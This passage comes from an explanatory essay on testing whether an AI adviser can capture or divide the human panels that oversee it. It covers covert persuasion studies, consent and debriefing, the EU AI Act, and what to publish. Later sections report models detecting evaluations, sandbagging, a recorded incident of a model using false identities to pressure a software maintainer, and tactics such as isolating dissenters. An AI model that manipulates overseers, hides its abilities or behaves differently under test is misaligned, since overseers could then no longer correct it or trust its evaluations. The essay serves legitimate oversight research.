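The moderators complained to the university. They also accused the researchers of switching to personalised arguments without a new ethics review, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

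The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding, and the researchers did not follow it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers then decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data. The committee announced stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

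Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* reports that the AI was three to six times as successful as people at changing minds. Ethics aside, that figure is doubtful. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* points out that the researchers didn't control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts, so they could not be sure who was persuading whom.

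After the study ended, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them and found that the AI claimed a personal identity or experience in 43 percent. They couldn't compare models because the archive doesn't record which model wrote which comment.

In the Horizons interview, the bioethicist Samia Hurst says an ethics committee should waive consent only if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method could answer the question, and the knowledge is worth the intrusion. The researchers should tell participants what happened as soon as possible afterwards and let them remove their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher needs a school's permission to work with its pupils. She thinks the posts about trauma probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, but admits she might not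 have predicted them.

For a hospital committee, management would have the moderators' role. But management's permission can't replace each reviewer's consent, and reviewers may find it hard to refuse something their employer has approved. Someone outside the hospital should therefore recruit them and not tell management who declined.

An earlier covert experiment, which involved no AI, came closer to testing an oversight panel. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux, a widely used operating system, to find weaknesses in how they review changes. Sen and colleagues report that the researchers did not inform the maintainers or get proper approval first, and that the episode led to calls for new ethics boards in computer science. The maintainers were protecting real software, and the experiment took time they needed for genuine reviews.

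### Protections and their costs

| Protection | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to possible deception | The choice of people who object to any deception | Those who agree may differ from those who refuse |
| Consent to being targeted, without details | The choice of people who would accept false facts but not an attempt to turn colleagues against them | Members may distrust honest advisers too |
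| Strangers instead of colleagues | Friendships and careers | The test can't show how established trust helps or hinders the AI |
| Harmless topics | Beliefs that affect life outside the experiment | Members may care less and give in more easily |
| Stopping rules | Members who are becoming distressed | The most divided panels never reach a decision |
| Independent monitor | Members who feel unable to object | Money, and less natural behaviour from people who know that someone is watching |
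| Joint debriefing | Relations between members, who all hear the same explanation | Members may learn who believed what about whom |

A consent form that says "some information may be inaccurate" is enough for a test in which the AI only misrepresents the pump log. The form for a division test should say that the AI may try to influence how members see each other, because a reviewer who accepts false statements about a pump has not agreed to false statements about herself. Participants in every arm should get the same form, so that any added suspicion affects honest and steering advisers alike.

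Sen and colleagues compare such experiments to medical challenge studies, which expose healthy volunteers to a disease under controlled conditions and use the lowest dose that works. A panel test could begin with a short discussion in a shared chat, and add private channels only if the first panels recover well. The experimenters could forbid the AI from inventing accusations against members while letting it argue about the pumps.

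Restricting the AI reduces the risk to participants, but it also reduces the effect being measured. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its case for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 points when they let it invent evidence. A panel test that forbade lying would therefore probably understate what an unrestricted AI could do.

The monitor needs to see the private messages as well as the shared chat, and should not work for the company whose AI is being tested. Experimenters should count the panels that the monitor stops as a separate outcome, because these may be the most divided.

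### Can a debriefing undo the damage?

There is encouraging evidence that researchers can undo changes in belief. After Costello and colleagues' AI argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second AI, which had been given the whole earlier conversation and told to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below the start.

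The participants gave their last rating immediately after this correction, so the experiments don't show whether its effect lasts. Some people may have marked down the theory to show that they had understood the message. The drop in ratings below their starting point did little harm here, because a fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories as false. On a panel, overcorrection could leave reviewers doubting true facts about the pumps because the AI had mentioned them.

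Correcting only false claims also does not undo the effect of true but misleading ones. The AI that had to be accurate still persuaded people to some extent, which Costello and colleagues attribute to selective emphasis and missing context. If the steering AI left out the patients' weights, for example, researchers have to supply them in the debriefing.

No study appears to have tested whether a debriefing restores trust between people an AI has set against each other, but an older experiment gives some reason for concern. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, gave participants false scores on an unfamiliar task and then explained that the scores had been decided at random. Participants, and observers who had heard the explanation, still judged the participants' ability partly by the false scores. Explaining why such impressions persist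 generally corrected participants' views of themselves. A reviewer who learns that the AI made up claims about a colleague's incompetence might likewise still think a little less of that colleague.

Some of the damage will come from things the members really said. If a reviewer called his colleague dishonest, she may not forgive him just because an AI encouraged him. The experimenters could first speak to each member alone, so that nobody discovers in front of the others that the AI fooled them. They could then bring the panel together, show which accusations the AI had made up, and give the members a problem to solve together, as Sherif's staff did. Nobody knows whether this works for adults after such a test, so experimenters should try it on a few pilot panels. A week later, they could ask members how much they trust each other and compare the answers with those from panels that received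 honest advice.

### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons" by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, a condition that closely resembles the definition of capture.

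The ban also applies only if the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the people deceived or to someone else. This condition matters most for experiments, but short accounts such as Jaidka and Ahmed's leave it out. Approving fictional pump software injures no patients, so a careful capture test would probably fall outside the ban, while secretly steering a committee that was choosing real pumps could fall within it.

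Article 2 of the Act also contains two research exemptions. The first covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The second covers research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company that tests an unreleased model on volunteers in a laboratory could rely on the second exemption.

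A university's position is less certain if it tests a chatbot already on sale. The second exemption no longer applies, and the first applies only if the chatbot, combined with the experimenters' instructions and software, counts as a new system developed solely for research. If it doesn't, the university has to rely on the absence of significant harm.

Researchers covered by either exemption must still follow data protection law. After the Reddit experiment, Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users, although she had not opened a formal investigation at that point. If a panel test lets the AI use personal facts about the reviewers, the experimenters should collect those facts in a questionnaire and ask the reviewers to consent to the AI using them.

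### What to publish

Other researchers can check an experiment properly only if they can see the AI's instructions and what it wrote. Costello and colleagues published their exact instructions and all the conversations. This probably gave manipulators little new information, because the standard GPT-4o already followed instructions to promote a conspiracy theory in 97 percent of conversations. Publication also benefited safety by showing that GPT-5.2, given similar instructions, usually argued against the theory, so other developers know that this is possible.

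A panel test could produce more dangerous material. Instructions refined over many pilot panels, or private messages that isolated a dissenter, might help someone divide or capture a real committee. The experimenters could publish the case file, the honest adviser's instructions, the scoring rules, the capture rates and the general types of tactic. An independent body could keep the rest and let vetted researchers examine it. Fewer people could then find mistakes, but outsiders could still check far more than they can in AI box games, whose players usually keep the whole conversation secret.

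The experimenters and the ethics board should agree on these rules before the first session. In Zurich, the argument over publication began only after the results existed. The moderators said publication would encourage more experiments without consent, as BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* reports, while the university called suppressing the results disproportionate. The consent form should also state who may read the transcripts, because colleagues can recognize panel members from an account of a quarrel even without their names.

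## How far do the results carry over to real overseers?

Most participants in persuasion experiments have little in common with the people who oversee AI systems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), crowd workers discussed British politics with an AI for nine minutes on average and could leave after two turns, whereas a hospital board might spend weeks on the pump software. The table shows how seven such differences could distort the capture rate that a test measures.

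| | Typical test | Real oversight body | Test's capture rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Members of the public | Specialists | Probably too high |
| Acquaintance | Strangers | Colleagues | Unknown |
| Stakes | A small bonus | Patients' safety | Probably too high |
| Duration | Minutes | Weeks or years | Unknown |
| Outside advice | None | Other experts, the internet | Probably too high |
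| Written procedures | A short briefing | Checklists and sign-offs | Unknown |
| Accountability | None | Members answer for mistakes | Too high or too low, depending on the target position |

The evidence on expertise is indirect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Knowledge may offer some protection, but even the better-informed listeners were members of the public. Results can also differ by country. When Akbulut and colleagues compared participants in India with those in Britain and the United States, 22 of 24 comparisons showed a significant difference.

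Studies that use strangers as judges may overstate how easily an AI could divide overseers who know each other. The boys at Sherif's 1953 camp were hard to divide because they were already friends. Such studies may also understate how easily an AI could capture the group, because a reviewer whom the AI has convinced will probably have more influence on colleagues who trust her than on strangers.

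Higher stakes probably make people more careful. In Franzen and Mader's line-judging experiment, students conformed less when they were paid one franc per correct answer. Stakes also affect which measure to trust. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight persuasion strategies and found almost no correlation (0.18) between how much each changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. With only eight strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Still, a strategy that supplied many facts was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at changing behaviour, so reviewers' ratings are a poor substitute for their votes.

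Many tests also prevent participants from checking what they hear. Akbulut and colleagues stopped people in the policy experiments from leaving the browser window, because a search would have shown that the charities in the study were invented. A real reviewer could look up a false claim or call the manufacturer, although checking helps less if she asks another copy of the same AI.

A written procedure might require the panel to explain every failed run, and those explanations would mention the patients' weights. It might also show the AI exactly which requirements it has to meet. Experimenters could find out which effect is stronger by giving the hospital's real procedure to a random half of the panels.

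The effect of accountability depends on which decision the AI argues for. A reviewer who would have to answer for an accident has a reason to resist an AI that argues for approval and to agree with one that argues for rejection. If her manager is impatient to install the pumps, she could face the opposite pressure.

### When people know they are in an experiment

Participants may try to work out what an experiment is about. Reviewers who guess that the adviser is trying to mislead them will check its claims more carefully than they would at work, which lowers the capture rate. Others may go along with the adviser because they think the researchers want them to, or because nobody will really use the pumps.

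An honest-adviser arm doesn't fully correct for participants who agree with the adviser to be polite. If the honest adviser reports facts without recommending a decision, these participants have nothing to agree with. In the steering arm they do, so their polite agreement would count as excess capture.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* offers some evidence that participants were not just being polite. Listeners who had talked to the AI still differed from the control group five to ten months later, which is hard to explain if they had only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. However, most of the effect had faded by then, and some of the part that faded could have been politeness.

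Experimenters could measure this reaction by telling a random half of the panels, "We expect most panels to follow the adviser." If approval hardly differs between the two halves, playing along probably isn't a serious problem. Experimenters should also ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was about, and check whether those who guessed correctly voted differently.

### When the AI knows it is in an experiment

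An AI may also behave differently in a test than in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them to tell which were which. The score is roughly how often a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Scores ranged from 76 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

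Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores don't measure how often a model would notice a test unprompted. A panel test might still be easy to recognise, because a real hospital is unlikely to tell an AI to get faulty software approved. A model that recognised the test might hide its abilities or behave unusually well. It might also manipulate more freely, because deceiving people in a simulation seems to have no consequences.

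Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Both studies changed models' written thoughts, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

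*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

One possible remedy is to change the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, so outside experimenters would usually need the developer's help.

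### Able to manipulate, or willing to?

A model can also get a low score by refusing to manipulate. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. In one test, models had to write paragraphs supporting false claims, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64 percent of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the listener 91 percent of the time, compared with a median of 63 percent across the models.

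The 91 percent may overstate how persuasive GPT-5.6 Sol is, because the model might have argued mainly for claims that were easy to defend. The listener was also a language model, which may not respond as people do. But a score that counted every correction as a failed attempt would have understated a strong persuader's ability.

Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every round of one manipulation test and nearly every round of another. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a low manipulation score may reflect strong safeguards rather than weak ability.

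Suppose one AI tries to steer 5 percent of panels and captures 40 percent of those, while another tries to steer 80 percent and captures 2.5 percent of those. Both capture 2 percent of all panels. If someone removed their safeguards and told them to steer every panel, the first could capture 40 percent of panels, but the second only 2.5 percent. A combined score would not show this difference, so capability and propensity need separate tests.

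A capability test should report how often the AI refused to steer the judges or argued for the other side. Developers can also test a version that has not yet had its final safety training.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would argue for plainly harmful acts, such as torture, when asked. GPT-4o tried most of the time, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about 30 percent of the time, and o3 almost always refused. These figures measure willingness to obey a request to manipulate. They don't show how persuasive the attempts were (capability) or whether the models would have made them unasked (propensity).

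A model's propensity to manipulate also seems to depend on the situation. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite an experiment by Zaman and colleagues that ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings. The rankings barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.055. A model that rarely manipulates customers in a sales game might therefore still try to manipulate its overseers.

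Hidden ability is harder to detect than refusal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trains five models, some of which deliberately underperform in tests, and another team has to identify which ones do. Before relying on a panel test, experimenters could run a similar exercise with a persuasive model trained to seem clumsy.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded a model using false identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, so the incident shows that a model can do this unprompted, but not how often this happens or how often such pressure would succeed. One person's refusal is also weak evidence of how a panel would respond. AISI can't yet tell how far the model believed it was in a fictional test.

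### What no captures in 30 panels means

Suppose a steering AI captures none of 30 panels. If its true capture rate is p and the panels are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^30. The highest rate that still gives the result a 5 percent chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

The 9.5 percent figure is the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval. If an AI that captured panels at that rate advised 200 hospital boards, it could capture 19 of them. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 299 panels without a capture.

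The calculation assumes that the experimenters can tell which panels were captured. If some panels would approve the software without being steered, the experimenters have to compare steered panels with honestly advised ones, which leaves more uncertainty. If 6 of 60 panels in each group approve, the measured excess capture is zero, but its 95 percent confidence interval extends about 11 percentage points in each direction.

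Both calculations apply only to the AI as the experimenters prompted it. If a weak prompt led the AI to steer only ten of the 30 panels, only those ten are evidence of its ability, and the upper limit rises to 26 percent. If it didn't steer any of them, even an AI that could capture every panel would have captured none, so the limit of 9.5 percent would not be evidence about its capability.

The health experiment by Akbulut and colleagues shows how much the prompt can affect the result. When the AI had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, it reversed people's preferences between two supplements no more often than one-sided information cards did. It reversed them significantly more often when told to use manipulative techniques. Researchers who had tried only the first prompt might have concluded that the AI could do no better than the cards.

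Experimenters can guard against this mistake by first checking that the same AI and prompt can change individual listeners' decisions on a similar case. If the AI also fails with individuals, a null result with panels may only mean that the prompt was weak. Experimenters should also read the panel transcripts and count how often the AI argued for the target position.

### Influence that builds over months

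A test that lasts an afternoon can't reproduce a working relationship. Over several months, an AI could praise a reviewer's judgment, agree with her in small disputes and save her hours of reading. She might come to ask the AI about a test log before reading it herself, or trust the AI more than a colleague who often disagrees with her. No message would need to contain a lie, so a search for false claims might find nothing.

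Whether such influence grows or fades over time is uncertain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leaves open whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect of a single one. Claude became slightly less persuasive with each question in the quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, but all ten questions came in one session.

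Studies that follow chatbot users over several weeks have measured attachment and dependence rather than decisions, and their findings are mixed:

- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which people had seven short chats with a chatbot over three weeks. They liked it less and told it less about themselves as time went on. The experiment dates from 2021, so a current model might hold people's interest better.
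- In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used a chatbot for longer each day became slightly more emotionally dependent on it. They chose how long to use it, so dependence may have caused the heavier use. On average, dependence did not rise significantly from week to week.
- *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compared active users with a baseline group for five weeks. The change in dependence on AI differed by only 0.7 percentage points between the groups, but the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 11 points in each direction.

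*Talk2AI* (2026) comes closest to studying repeated persuasion. It had people discuss the same topic with the same model over four weeks and measured persuasion at every session, so researchers could use its data to check whether influence on individuals accumulates. Its participants discussed subjects such as climate change and did not oversee anything.

Steering a real committee for months would be hard to justify ethically, but experimenters could study the effect of a long relationship without doing so. They could give an honest AI assistant to a random half of 120 committees for three months, while the other half worked without one. Every committee would then take the same one-day capture test, using an AI with the same name as the assistant, after its members had consented to possible deception. If the committees that had used the assistant approved faulty software more often, familiarity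 would have made them easier to capture. The experimenters could also record how often members opened the original documents before asking the AI during the three months, which might reveal growing dependence before it affected a decision.
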